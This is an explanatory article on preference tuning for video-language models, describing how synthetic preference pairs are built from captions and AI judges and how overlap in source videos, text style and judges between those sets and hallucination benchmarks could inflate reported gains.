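# Overlap between synthetic preference data and evaluation sets in video preference tuning

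## What video preference tuning is and how its success is measured

Video preference tuning is a stage of training that teaches a video-language model to favour some replies over others. The model takes a video and a text prompt, for example a question about what happens in the video, and replies in text. Developers often use preference tuning to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the video does not support. They usually report success as a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test videos and questions. Much of the training material is synthetic, meaning that AI models caption public videos, write questions about them and grade the replies.

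Most of these models work from a few still frames. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, a small connecting network converts those numbers into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply. LLaVA-Hound, the model in Zhang, Gui and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), follows this design, with an existing encoder, a two-layer connector and the language model Vicuna.

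The model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the visual input, the prompt and the tokens already written. A model therefore assigns some probability to any reply, including replies it would almost never produce, and preference tuning makes use of this. Because each token depends on the earlier tokens as well as on the frames, a fluent sentence can go on to describe things the frames don't show.

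### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in a model's reply that the video contradicts or does not support. One example in *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a clip of a man kneeling on the ground to work on a bicycle tyre. When asked whether the person was sitting on the bicycle and riding it, the model ShareGPT4Video answered that he was, which is a wrong action. A reply that described a dog beside him, when the clip had none, would contain an invented object. If the man took the wheel off and then patched the tyre, a reply that reversed these steps would get the order of events wrong.

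In both text and captioned images, people near bicycles are usually riding them, which is a plausible cause of the riding error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that models learn this association and rely on it when a clip shows something less common.

Definitions of video hallucination vary. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as plausible text that contradicts what the video shows. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls such contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and also includes extrinsic hallucinations, which the video can neither confirm nor refute. An extrinsic hallucination may still be true, as when a model is shown only half a recipe and reports the usual last step.

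### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

A preference pair is two replies to the same video and question, with the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one marked "rejected". For the bicycle clip, the chosen reply might be "He is repairing the bicycle" and the rejected reply "He is riding the bicycle". The collection of pairs is called the preference set. LLaVA-Hound's preference set held about 17,000 pairs, and ChatGPT's scores determined which replies were good enough to be chosen.

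Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for text models as a replacement for a more cumbersome procedure, in which developers first train a separate model to predict human preferences and then use reinforcement learning against its scores. DPO adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. With a video added to the input, as in LLaVA-Hound, training minimises this quantity, the loss:

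$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(V,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,V)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,V)}\right)\right]$$

- $V$ is the video and $x$ the question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $D$ is the preference set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
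- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,V)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training can change.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability according to a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
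- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. LLaVA-Hound used 0.1.

Each fraction compares the current model with the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen reply's fraction grows relative to the rejected reply's.

Suppose the starting model gives the repairing reply a probability of 0.02 and the riding reply 0.04, so it favors the wrong one. (These numbers are made up, and real replies have far smaller probabilities.) Before the first update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive then pushes the log-probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. Both pushes have the same weight, here 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The weight is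 larger the more the model misorders the pair relative to its starting point.

Suppose an unrealistically large training step raises the probability of the repairing reply from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowers that of the riding reply from 0.04 to 0.02. The fractions become 1.5 and 0.5. Their logarithms differ by 1.10, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.11. Since $\sigma(0.11)$ is about 0.527, the loss drops to 0.640. The next update from this pair is slightly weaker.

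Only the relative change between the two replies affects the loss, so it would have dropped to the same value if the repairing reply had fallen to 0.018 and the riding reply to 0.012, because 0.9 divided by 0.3 is also 3. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true. The video is part of the input, but training can teach the model about accuracy only through the labels. If the chosen replies in a preference set are more accurate and also longer, or closer to the phrasing of one particular captioning model, the same updates favour length or that phrasing along with accuracy.

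### Two ways to test for hallucination

VideoHallucer, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, has 948 videos and 1,800 paired yes/no questions in five categories, among them objects and their relations, the timing of events, and facts that the clip does not show. Each pair has a basic question, to which the answer is normally yes, and a hallucinated question, which adds something false or unsupported. One pair in the published data is about a clip on making Waldorf salad. The basic question asks whether, according to the video, one should dice the apples (yes). The hallucinated question asks whether one should chill the dish. Chilling is a sensible step, but the clip does not show it, so the answer is no. Wang and colleagues made questions like this by cutting the last steps out of instructional videos.

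A model scores a point only if it gets both questions of a pair right. Without this rule, a model that said yes to everything would score very well on the basic questions, and several 2024 models came close to doing that. The rule also lowers the score a model can get by guessing, since random answers are right on average for half of single yes/no questions but only a quarter of pairs. The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' results and adds a more recent model from *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026), an audit of video benchmarks.

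| Model | Basic questions (%) | Hallucinated questions (%) | Both correct (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO (7B) | 62.5 | 60.9 | 32.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| PLLaVA (7B) | 75.1 | 55.5 | 38.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.58 | 68.83 | 49.58 | Gong and colleagues |
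| Humans | 90 | 88.8 | 85 | Wang and colleagues |

A program scores the model by comparing its yes or no with the reference answer, the answer counted as correct. Wang and colleagues chose this format partly because scores for free descriptions vary with the wording of the prompt and the length of the reply, and partly because they did not trust language models, which also hallucinate, to grade hallucination.

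EventHallusion uses both formats. It has 400 videos, with 409 yes/no questions and 302 requests for a free description. Many of the videos show rare events, where a guess is likely to be wrong. A program checks the first word of each reply to the yes/no questions, and a judge scores the descriptions. A judge is a model that grades replies, either to label training pairs or to score a benchmark. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. It compares the description with a short written statement of the event and answers yes or no on whether they agree. For videos that mix common and rare events, it instead answers whether the description mentions the rare one.

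In one example, the written event is a sheep skateboarding. Video-LLaVA described a goat walking along a pavement with a skateboard under its legs, and the judge marked this wrong because the description did not include skateboarding. The judge's instructions are to consider only the event and the action, not objects, setting or atmosphere. It also has no access to the video, so an invented dog in an otherwise correct description of a bicycle repair would not lower the model's score.

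The description task is much harder than the yes/no task. When GPT-4o was itself evaluated, it got 91.93% of the yes/no questions and 48.01% of the descriptions right, while Video-LLaVA got 45.97% and 7.62%. Cai and colleagues combine the two scores into one average weighted by the number of items, and they use a newer judge, gpt-5.6-luna. An EventHallusion percentage can therefore measure different things in different papers.

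A yes/no question tests whether a model rejects someone else's false claim, while the description task tests whether the model's own account gets the main event right. Neither format counts the false statements in a free reply, though most people would take "hallucinates less" to mean fewer of them.

### What a gain is, and what could inflate it

The gain from preference tuning is a model's benchmark score after tuning minus its score before. LLaVA-Hound averaged 62.65% on three video question-answering benchmarks before DPO and 70.75% after, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. These were general benchmarks with one-word reference answers, which Zhang, Gui and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-Hound, say are a poor way to detect hallucination. Huang and colleagues' survey lists accuracy improvements on each method's main benchmark of 5.9% for PaMi-VDPO and 36.5% for VistaDPO, both of which train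 on preferences.

Under that definition, a gain has to be measured on the same model. Wang and colleagues credit DPO with reducing hallucination because LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO beat Video-LLaVA, which had similar tuning data, by 32.0 to 17.8. These are two different models, so the difference is not a gain. The DPO model also did far worse on the basic questions, at 62.5 against 95.1, which looks at least partly like a shift from saying yes towards saying no. PLLaVA, which uses the same language model without DPO, beat both.

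The test set-up also has to stay fixed. Gong and colleagues report 49.58% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VideoHallucer, while Cai and colleagues report 51.96% for a model of the same name. They may well have used different frame counts or ways of averaging. This 2.4-point gap, with no tuning, is as large as some published improvements, so a "before" score copied from another paper is not much use.

When developers hold everything but the tuning fixed, it is reasonable to read a higher score as evidence of fewer hallucinations. The two versions of the model share an architecture, a starting point and a test, so, random variation aside, the tuning caused the gain. Concluding that the model hallucinates less also requires assuming that the tuning could raise the score only by making replies more faithful to the video. That assumption is shakier, because a correct answer can come from somewhere other than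 the footage. Gong and colleagues checked the evidence behind correct answers from three video systems on long videos and found that 42–65% of those answers could lack support in the video.

One possible source is overlap between the preference set and the test. Suppose a developer takes the bicycle clip from a public video collection (the source corpus). A captioner (a model that writes text descriptions of videos) describes the clip as "a man kneels beside an upturned bicycle and tightens the rear wheel". A judge then marks a reply with nearly those words as chosen. Later, a benchmark includes another clip from the same video, with a reference answer written by the same captioner and replies graded by the same judge. This example shows three kinds of overlap.

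- **Source overlap:** the training and test items come from the same video, or from the same source corpus, so the tuned model may recognise the man, the yard and the bicycle.
- **Style overlap:** the training and test text shares an author model, level of detail, length or question format, so the tuned model may have learned to phrase its replies the way the reference answer does.
- **Judge overlap:** the same model, or models of one family, labels the preference set and scores the benchmark, so the tuned model may have learned what that judge likes, including its mistakes.

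Any of the three kinds of overlap could raise the score without making the model better at describing new videos in its own words, as judged by a grader whose preferences were not used in tuning. Overlap could also occur alongside a real improvement. An eight-point gain might come from better faithfulness, from overlap, or from both, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases. How much of a reported gain would remain if each kind of overlap were removed is an open question.

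## How captions of public videos become preference pairs

Whether a benchmark overlaps with a preference set depends on how developers built the set. The usual method comes from LLaVA-Hound, which Zhang and colleagues posted in April 2024 and published at NAACL a year later. They describe it as the first successful use of DPO on a video-language model.

The central idea was to have a text model grade replies against a written caption instead of the video, mainly because it cost less. A video typically takes 2,048 tokens of a model's input, while one of these captions takes about 140. Grading the replies cost less than $20, compared with $3,000 for 10,000 human judgements in an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF.

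### Captioning 900,000 videos

Zhang and colleagues took 400,000 videos from WebVid, 450,000 from VIDAL and 50,000 from ActivityNet. WebVid and VIDAL cover general subjects, while ActivityNet covers human activities such as sports and crafts. The identifiers in the paper's ActivityNet examples end in a scene number, such as Scene-003 or Scene-006, so at least some of the 50,000 entries are scenes from longer uploads. A benchmark could use another scene from the same upload under a different file name.

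They extracted ten evenly spaced frames from each video and passed them to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images but not video. The prompt gave GPT-4V the role of a customer service agent responsible for an uploaded video. It had to write a summary, a detailed description covering attributes such as colour, shape and number, and an imaginary conversation with a customer. Only the detailed description went into the training data.

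The prompt also included any caption the video already had. One short clip was captioned "When you flip a pancake (pt.26) #shorts". GPT-4V's description is far longer and includes a spatula that looks like a Stormtrooper helmet, a Snapchat handle on the screen and the words "U R CLAWSOME!" on the cooked side of the pancake. The original caption was little help there, but in other cases GPT-4V may have copied facts from it that the ten frames don't show. A benchmark whose writers worked from the same original captions would then share those facts.

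Later steps can use only the facts about a video that its caption contains, and some of those facts are wrong. Human annotators checked 75 captions, 25 from each corpus. They found 21 errors in 14 captions and 12 omissions in 8, so nearly one caption in five had at least one error. GPT-4V gave the words on a shirt as "Johnny's BBQ" when they were "Jimmy's BBQ", and it described a man's blue trousers as a blue stool. In a field hockey clip, it gave the score as 0–2 and left out the change to 1–2.

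The true error rate may be higher. In one caption, GPT-4V described a truck as approaching and its engine as getting louder, although it had only still images. The annotators marked the direction as wrong, since the truck was driving away, but did not list the sound as an error.

GPT-4V also sometimes confused the order of events when it received several frames in one request. In *ShareGPT4Video*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that this problem got worse as the number of frames grew, and that joining the frames into one large image lost detail. They instead captioned the first frame, had GPT-4V describe only the changes from each frame to the next, and had GPT-4 merge these notes into one caption.

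A later benchmark could use the same videos as this step, and its captions could also reflect GPT-4V's selection of what to mention. If GPT-4V tends to describe clothing at length and omit small objects (it did miss a cup in a runner's hand), training and test captions would have the same emphasis and gaps, even if they described entirely different videos.

### Writing questions from the captions

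ChatGPT then wrote three question-answer pairs for each caption in a sample, working from the caption alone. For a caption about two people on a soccer field, one question was what the individuals perform in the video, and the reference answer was that they perform a sequence of movements, including running and skillful footwork. ChatGPT was instructed to give enough detail to answer each question fully and to add nothing the caption did not contain or imply.

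The two versions of the paper differ on the size of this sample. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 captions, with 20,000 from ActivityNet and 30,000 each from WebVid and VIDAL, which makes 240,000 question-answer pairs. In the published version, they drew 300,000 captions, released 900,000 question-answer pairs and trained on a random 240,000 of them.

Both accounts give the same amount of training text, but they imply different numbers of videos. A random 240,000 out of 900,000 would involve about 182,000 captions, more than twice as many as in the preprint. ActivityNet's share is a quarter in the preprint and would be about 6% in the published version, if the 300,000 captions were a random sample of the whole collection. The two accounts would therefore lead to quite different estimates of how much of an ActivityNet benchmark the model had trained on.

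This step determines the form of the questions and the wording of the reference answers. ChatGPT writes the answers in full sentences that often repeat part of the question. A benchmark would have the same form if its developers gave captions to ChatGPT with a similar prompt, and Zhang and colleagues built one that way.

The model also trained on much of this text before preference tuning. It first learned to reproduce all 900,000 captions and then trained on the 240,000 question-answer pairs, with image data mixed in at both stages. The score before preference tuning therefore already includes some of the effect of any overlap, and the gain excludes that part.

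### Sampling and grading the replies

The replies in LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 of the questions and sampled six replies to each at temperature 1.0, for a total of 120,000. At this setting the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computed, so the six replies usually differ.

ChatGPT wrote a short explanation for each reply and then graded the reply from 1 to 5. It received the caption, the question, the reference answer and the reply, but not the video. One example in the paper is a question about the second symbol someone draws on a sheet of paper. The model's replies included a pound sign, a yen sign and a dollar sign. According to the caption, the symbol was a yen sign, so ChatGPT gave the dollar reply 2 out of 5.

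ChatGPT graded the replies on relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Accuracy meant agreement with the reference answer, and completeness meant covering everything in it. Neither involves the footage, so an error in a caption can carry over into the labels. If ChatGPT had written a question about the words on the shirt, the correct answer, "Jimmy's BBQ", would probably get a low grade, and "Johnny's BBQ" could become the chosen reply. ChatGPT might also treat a true detail as invented, and mark the reply down, if GPT-4V had left that detail out of the caption. The completeness criterion probably favors longer replies. When GPT-4V graded a sample using the video frames, it preferred the same reply as ChatGPT a little over 70% of the time, excluding ties.

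To form a pair, Zhang and colleagues took one reply with a grade of 3 or more as chosen and one with a grade below 3 as rejected. They dropped a question if all six replies fell on the same side of that cutoff. This left about 17,000 pairs. At one pair per question, this means the model gave both passing and failing replies to about 85% of the questions.

The paper's text and its diagram give different rules for choosing the two replies. The text describes a random choice from each side, while the diagram pairs the highest grade with the lowest. For six replies with grades of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the diagram's rule always pairs the 5 with the 1. A random choice allows eight different pairs, including a 3 and a 2, which are only one point apart, a small difference when the judge is working from a caption that may contain errors.

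The model wrote both replies in each pair, so ChatGPT's phrasing affects only which replies are selected, because replies closer to the reference answer tend to get higher grades. When Zhang and colleagues used the reference answers themselves as the chosen replies, accuracy fell about three points below the starting model's.

A benchmark could share this step's grading rule. If a test has ChatGPT score replies against a caption and a reference answer, and counts a score of 3 or more as correct, it rewards the same property that made a reply "chosen" in training.

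### Getting wrong answers from damaged videos

*Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (Sarkar and Etemad, 2025) obtains both halves of the pair differently. Its method, RRPO, takes the chosen reply from VideoChat-IT, a public collection of videos with questions and answers. Sarkar and Etemad used eight of its component datasets: Kinetics-700, Something-Something v2, VideoChat, VideoChatGPT, CLEVRER, NExT-QA, EgoQA and TGIF.

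The target model produced the rejected reply by answering the same question after 25–50% of each frame was hidden and the frames were shuffled. This was meant to make the model rely on the question's wording and on what usually happens in such scenes.

Some of these guesses are right, so Sarkar and Etemad checked them and kept the wrong ones. A program compared multiple-choice and yes/no answers with the reference answer. For open questions, GPT-4o-mini was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labeled the reply correct, wrong or undecided. For long replies, GPT-4o-mini also listed the differences between the reply and the reference answer, then rewrote the reference answer to include the errors. After removing duplicates, they had between 21,000 and 25,000 samples for each of three models.

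Making the rejected reply by rewriting the correct answer limits how much training can reward style. If the correct answer were a long description of the bicycle repair, the rejected reply would be nearly the same description with "riding" in place of "repairing". Both would have about the same length, tone and sentence structure, so training could not favour the correct answer for any of these.

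The loss narrows the comparison further. DPO compares the probabilities of whole replies, and RRPO compares only the phrases that differ:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x,V)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x,V)}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of differing phrases, and $y_{w,i}$ and $y_{l,i}$ are the $i$-th such phrase in the chosen and rejected replies. Each probability also depends on the words before the phrase. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ plus a penalty that grows as the tuned model's token probabilities along the chosen reply diverge from the reference model's. Sarkar and Etemad argue that without the penalty, the model could learn to produce short, incomplete replies that contain little more than the key phrases.

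A benchmark could share both videos and reference answers with RRPO. Some of RRPO's sources are also missing from its list of datasets. ActivityNet is not listed, but Zhang and colleagues note that VideoChatGPT's roughly 100,000 instructions are all about ActivityNet videos. The chosen answers come from eight separate datasets, so no single captioner set their style. GPT-4o-mini has more influence on the rejected answers, because it decides which open-ended answers count as wrong and writes the longer ones.

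The way developers produce the rejected replies can greatly affect the result. Sarkar and Etemad tuned VideoChat2 on several versions of the set. Its VideoHallucer score fell from 23.1 to 16.0 when the rejected replies were responses to intact videos, and rose to 32.9 when they were responses to masked and randomly shuffled videos. Both versions used the same datasets, reference answers and checking model, so overlap between these and VideoHallucer can't by itself explain the 17-point difference between the versions, though it could still account for part of the gain over the starting model.

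### Doing without captions, and without a judge

*VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) built its preference pairs from 3,000 ActivityNet videos without using captions or existing answers. InternVL2.5-38B, a model that accepts images and video, wrote questions about spatial layout, the order of events and continuity between distant parts of a video. The target model then answered from a densely sampled video to produce the chosen reply. For the rejected replies, it received one frame per second and instructions to make a certain kind of mistake, such as presenting a car as new when it was the same car from another angle.

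Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, then compared the replies as text to check that each rejected reply contradicted the chosen one, and that the chosen one answered the question without obvious errors. This filtering cut 90,000 pairs to 7,020, or about 8%. The check did not use the footage, so a coherent misreading of the video by the target model could enter the preference set as the better answer.

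In this recipe, no captioner chooses facts that a benchmark could share, but the source corpus is still ActivityNet. Two of the four models that Kulkarni and Fazli tuned, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, also came from the same model families as the question writer and the checker.

They trained the same four models on LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs for comparison. Two of them, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, lost 1.2 to 2.4 points on each of seven general benchmarks, whereas LLaVA-Hound had gained 8.1 points on its own tests. One plausible reason is that the replies in those pairs came from an earlier stage of LLaVA-Hound, so the other models were learning to avoid mistakes they might not have made. The tests also differed, since several of the seven benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, while ChatGPT graded the answers on LLaVA-Hound's tests. The comparison can't separate these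 explanations, and it comes from the developers of a competing method.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, removed the judge as well. They kept a single answer from an existing dataset and varied the video. Strictly speaking this is no longer a preference pair, because there is only one reply. In its simplest form, the training increases this quantity, where $V$ is the original video, $V'$ an altered one and $y$ the answer:

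$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,V)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,V')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,V')}$$

The alterations included cropping the picture, reversing or shuffling the frames, and substituting another clip from the same long video. Because both sides of a pair have the same answer, its length and phrasing can't distinguish them. Ding and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over ordinary pairs, from which a model may learn linguistic style before it learns to match the video.

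An altered video can match the answer as well as the original does. If the question is about where a cup stands on a table, for example, a reversed clip still supports the answer, and training against it does harm. Ding and colleagues therefore made several altered versions of each video and gave more weight to those that changed the model's output most.

The 10,000 examples came from TemporalBench and LLaVA-Video-178k, and AI models generated the text in LLaVA-Video-178k. So even without a judge, a benchmark could use the same videos or the same model that wrote the answers. *CounterVid* (2026) combines pairs of replies with pairs of real and counterfactual videos.

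### When the replies are captions

Several newer projects tune models to write better captions, so each pair consists of two captions of the same video. In *SynPO* (2025), one model writes several captions and a language model scores them for factuality, fluency and self-consistency. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), a language model degrades a caption step by step to make a ranked series. *AVC-DPO* (2025) builds 1,991 pairs from the ShareGPT4Video collection, after removing any video that appears in its test benchmark.

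*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) has 125,000 pairs of captions describing limb movements. Experts verified every chosen caption. Some rejected captions come from simple rules that introduce errors about left and right. Gemini-3.5-Flash makes others by leaving out a movement, changing part of an action or inventing one, while keeping the original style. In a blind test, people told the rewritten captions from the human ones with 49.6% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Each type of error has a fixed severity, so the ranking does not depend on a judge's opinion. The dataset excludes all footage from the AVA corpus, and its training pool shares no source video with the 660 test sequences.

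Grading against text is still in use, however. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (October 2026) uses a captioner based on Qwen3-Omni to write 20 captions for each clip. A judge then picks the best caption and up to three bad ones: one with the worst visual errors, one with the worst sound errors, and one with the worst errors in timing or in matching sound to picture. The judge compares the captions with a reference text and does not look at the clip again, so, as in LLaVA-Hound, a mistake in that text can determine which caption becomes the chosen one.

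The table compares five of these recipes. Where developers reused existing questions and answers, whoever wrote the originals still matters for style overlap.

| Recipe | Source corpora | Captioner | Question writer | Chosen and rejected sides | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound | WebVid, VIDAL, ActivityNet | GPT-4V | ChatGPT | Both are the target model's replies | ChatGPT, using the caption and reference answer |
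| RRPO | Eight datasets in VideoChat-IT, with ActivityNet videos through VideoChatGPT | None added | Writers of the existing datasets | Chosen: dataset answer. Rejected: target model's reply to a damaged video, with long replies rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | A program for fixed-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini for open ones |
| VideoPASTA | ActivityNet | None | InternVL2.5-38B | Both are the target model's replies, the rejected one with fewer frames and instructions to err | Qwen2.5-32B, using text only |
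| PaMi-VDPO | Videos in TemporalBench and LLaVA-Video-178k | None added | Writers of the existing datasets | Same dataset answer, with the original video and altered ones | None |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Single-shot and multi-shot videos, without AVA footage | Experts verified the captions | None (captioning task) | Chosen: verified caption. Rejected: edit by rule or by Gemini-3.5-Flash | None for the ranking, which follows from the type of error |

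## Which videos appear in both training and test sets

The training data for LLaVA-Hound, VideoPASTA and, indirectly, RRPO includes videos from ActivityNet, and so do two of the main hallucination benchmarks. This doesn't prove that any model trained on its test videos, because ActivityNet has about 20,000 videos and two projects can pick different ones. The effect of sharing a source depends on how similar the training videos are to the test videos.

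### Four degrees of source overlap

The closest match is the same clip, with the same start and end, in both sets. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its preference set, VistaDPO-7k, in which the question is what a person poured into a container, the chosen reply is juice, and one rejected reply is the contents of a bag. If a test used that clip and asked what the person was pouring, the tuned model could recognise the clip and answer "juice" without making out the liquid. Other questions about the clip would also be easier, since the model would already have learned something about it.

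Two sets can also contain different clips of the same video. *VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) introduced the VidHalluc benchmark, which has many such clips. The supplement to *VIDHALLUC* (2025) describes cutting ActivityNet and YouCook2 videos into segments by action, then comparing the segments within each video to find suitable pairs. One test item joins two consecutive clips, in which someone starts a fire and then guts a fish, and asks for the order. A model trained on a caption of the whole video could use what it learned about the order of events. A model trained only on a third clip from that video could still use what it learned about the people, the setting and the objects.

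Training on a full video can also lower a model's score on questions about a clip from it. For VideoHallucer's question about chilling a Waldorf salad, Wang and colleagues removed the final steps from the clip. A model trained on the full video might answer yes because that video shows the chilling, but the correct answer for the clip is no.

Training and test sets can also be connected more loosely, through different videos from the same corpus. One VidHalluc pair contrasts ironing wax onto a ski with skiing. A model trained on other people's skiing videos wouldn't learn the answer, but it could learn what waxing looks like and that it usually comes before skiing. Much of this is real learning, but the gain is misleading if readers expect the same improvement on very different footage, such as security camera recordings.

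Finally, the training set may contain a re-upload or near-duplicate of a test video. People copy videos, crop them, add captions and post them under new addresses, so comparing file names would miss the match. For example, EventHallusion includes a clip of a woman falling off a paddle board, the sort of clip people repost. If another copy were in VIDAL, one of LLaVA-Hound's sources, the tuned model could carry over almost as much from it as from the test clip itself.

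### Where the benchmark videos come from

VidHalluc has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions. Li and colleagues took the videos from ActivityNet, YouCook2 (cooking) and VALOR32K. They looked for pairs of clips that are similar in meaning according to one type of image encoder and different in appearance according to another. For the yes/no questions about actions, they ask the same question about both clips, and the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Recognising the video the clips came from is therefore not enough to determine the right answer.

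Li and colleagues do not name a split (training, validation or test) when they describe how they collected the videos for VidHalluc. A preference set that used only ActivityNet's training split could therefore still share videos with VidHalluc.

VideoHallucer draws on more corpora. Wang and colleagues built its five categories from these sources:

| Category | Source corpora | Videos | Share of overall score |
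|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and relations | VidOR, VidVRD | 183 | 20% |
| Temporal | ActivityNet Captions, validation split | 165 | 20% |
| Semantic detail | HawkEye | 400 | 20% |
| Extrinsic factual | YouCook2, COIN, EDUVSUM | 200 | 20% |
| Extrinsic non-factual | The same 200 videos | – | 20% |

The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so the ActivityNet videos determine 20% of it, although they make up 17% of the collection. The 150 instructional videos from YouCook2 and COIN count in two categories and determine 30% of the score.

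The temporal questions also reuse text from ActivityNet Captions, which describes each event and gives its start and end times. Wang and colleagues inserted these descriptions into templates such as "Does {event} happen at the beginning of the video?" A preference set made from the same annotations could share the wording and times as well as the footage.

The semantic detail category uses pairs of clips that look alike, with questions about the differences between them. Overlap could lower scores here too, because a model trained on one clip might mistake the other for it and report the wrong detail.

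Zhang, Jiao and colleagues collected EventHallusion's videos from the internet, and for the rare events they kept only videos that three annotators all considered unusual. They avoided existing datasets such as ActivityNet because those show everyday events, which models already recognise well. They did this to make the test harder, but it also makes overlap with public datasets less likely. They blurred captions printed on the videos, so a test video could look slightly different from a copy in a training set.

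In October 2026, Cai and colleagues still used these collections, testing on 948 VideoHallucer videos and 397 EventHallusion videos. Their VideoHallucer set had 976 question pairs, compared with 1,000 in the original.

The matrix below compares the benchmarks with four preference sets. "Shared corpus only" means the benchmark and the preference set used the same corpus, but their developers do not document any specific video that appears in both. "Unknown" means the named sources neither establish nor rule out a connection.

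| Preference set | VidHalluc | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet) | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet) | Unknown |
| VideoPASTA | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet) | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet) | Unknown |
| RRPO | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet) | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet, VidOR) | Unknown |
| VistaDPO-7k | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet, YouCook2) | Shared corpus only (ActivityNet, YouCook2, VidOR) | Unknown |

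No cell in the matrix qualifies as "documented shared videos". PaMi-VDPO is not included because its videos came from two datasets whose own sources would need to be traced first.

Some of these connections are easy to miss because a dataset's name may not reveal where its videos came from. For example, both RRPO and VistaDPO-7k used NExT-QA, a question-answering dataset whose videos come from VidOR.

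Training and test sets drawn from the same corpus can share some videos with little effect on the test score. If VideoPASTA's 3,000 ActivityNet videos were a random sample of all 20,000, they would include about 25 of the 165 videos in VideoHallucer's temporal category. Those 25 would determine about 3% of the overall score, so answering every question about them correctly could add at most about 3 points. If the 3,000 videos all came from the training split, they would include none of the videos in this category.

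### The VistaDPO-7k case

Of the preference sets, VistaDPO-7k has the most connections to its own tests. Huang and colleagues sampled it from what they describe as the validation sets of 14 datasets, including MSR-VTT, MSVD, ActivityNet-QA and YouCook2. It has about 7,200 questions on 3,878 videos. For each question, GPT-4 rephrased the original dataset's correct answer as the chosen reply and wrote two rejected replies, one wrong but related to the video and one unrelated to it.

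PhD students then marked the relevant objects and moments in the videos. Two annotators worked on each video independently, and the team discarded samples on which the two disagreed.

Huang and colleagues do not give the number of pairs from each dataset. They list the sources for each of ten question types, which gives an upper limit for each dataset:

- MSR-VTT is a source for types that total 6,200 pairs.
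- ActivityNet-QA is a source for types that total 1,800 pairs.
- MSVD is a source for one type, with 1,200 pairs.
- YouCook2 is a source for one type, with 200 pairs.

The true numbers are lower because each type has several sources. The list also has at least one error. Its citation for STAR, one of the 14, is to a dataset of written dialogues, so readers have to guess which video dataset the developers meant.

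Four of the 14 datasets that VistaDPO-7k draws on are benchmarks: TempCompass, Tomato, VCGBench-Diverse and Video-MME. Sarkar and Etemad used TempCompass and Video-MME to test RRPO. Scores on those two benchmarks would be hard to interpret for a model tuned on VistaDPO-7k, because it may have trained on some of the test videos.

Huang and colleagues tuned Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA and tested them on MSVD-QA, MSR-VTT-QA, ActivityNet-QA and TGIF-QA. They describe these tests as zero-shot, which usually means that the model has not trained on the test dataset. For three of the four datasets, the preference set included material from the same dataset or its source collection.

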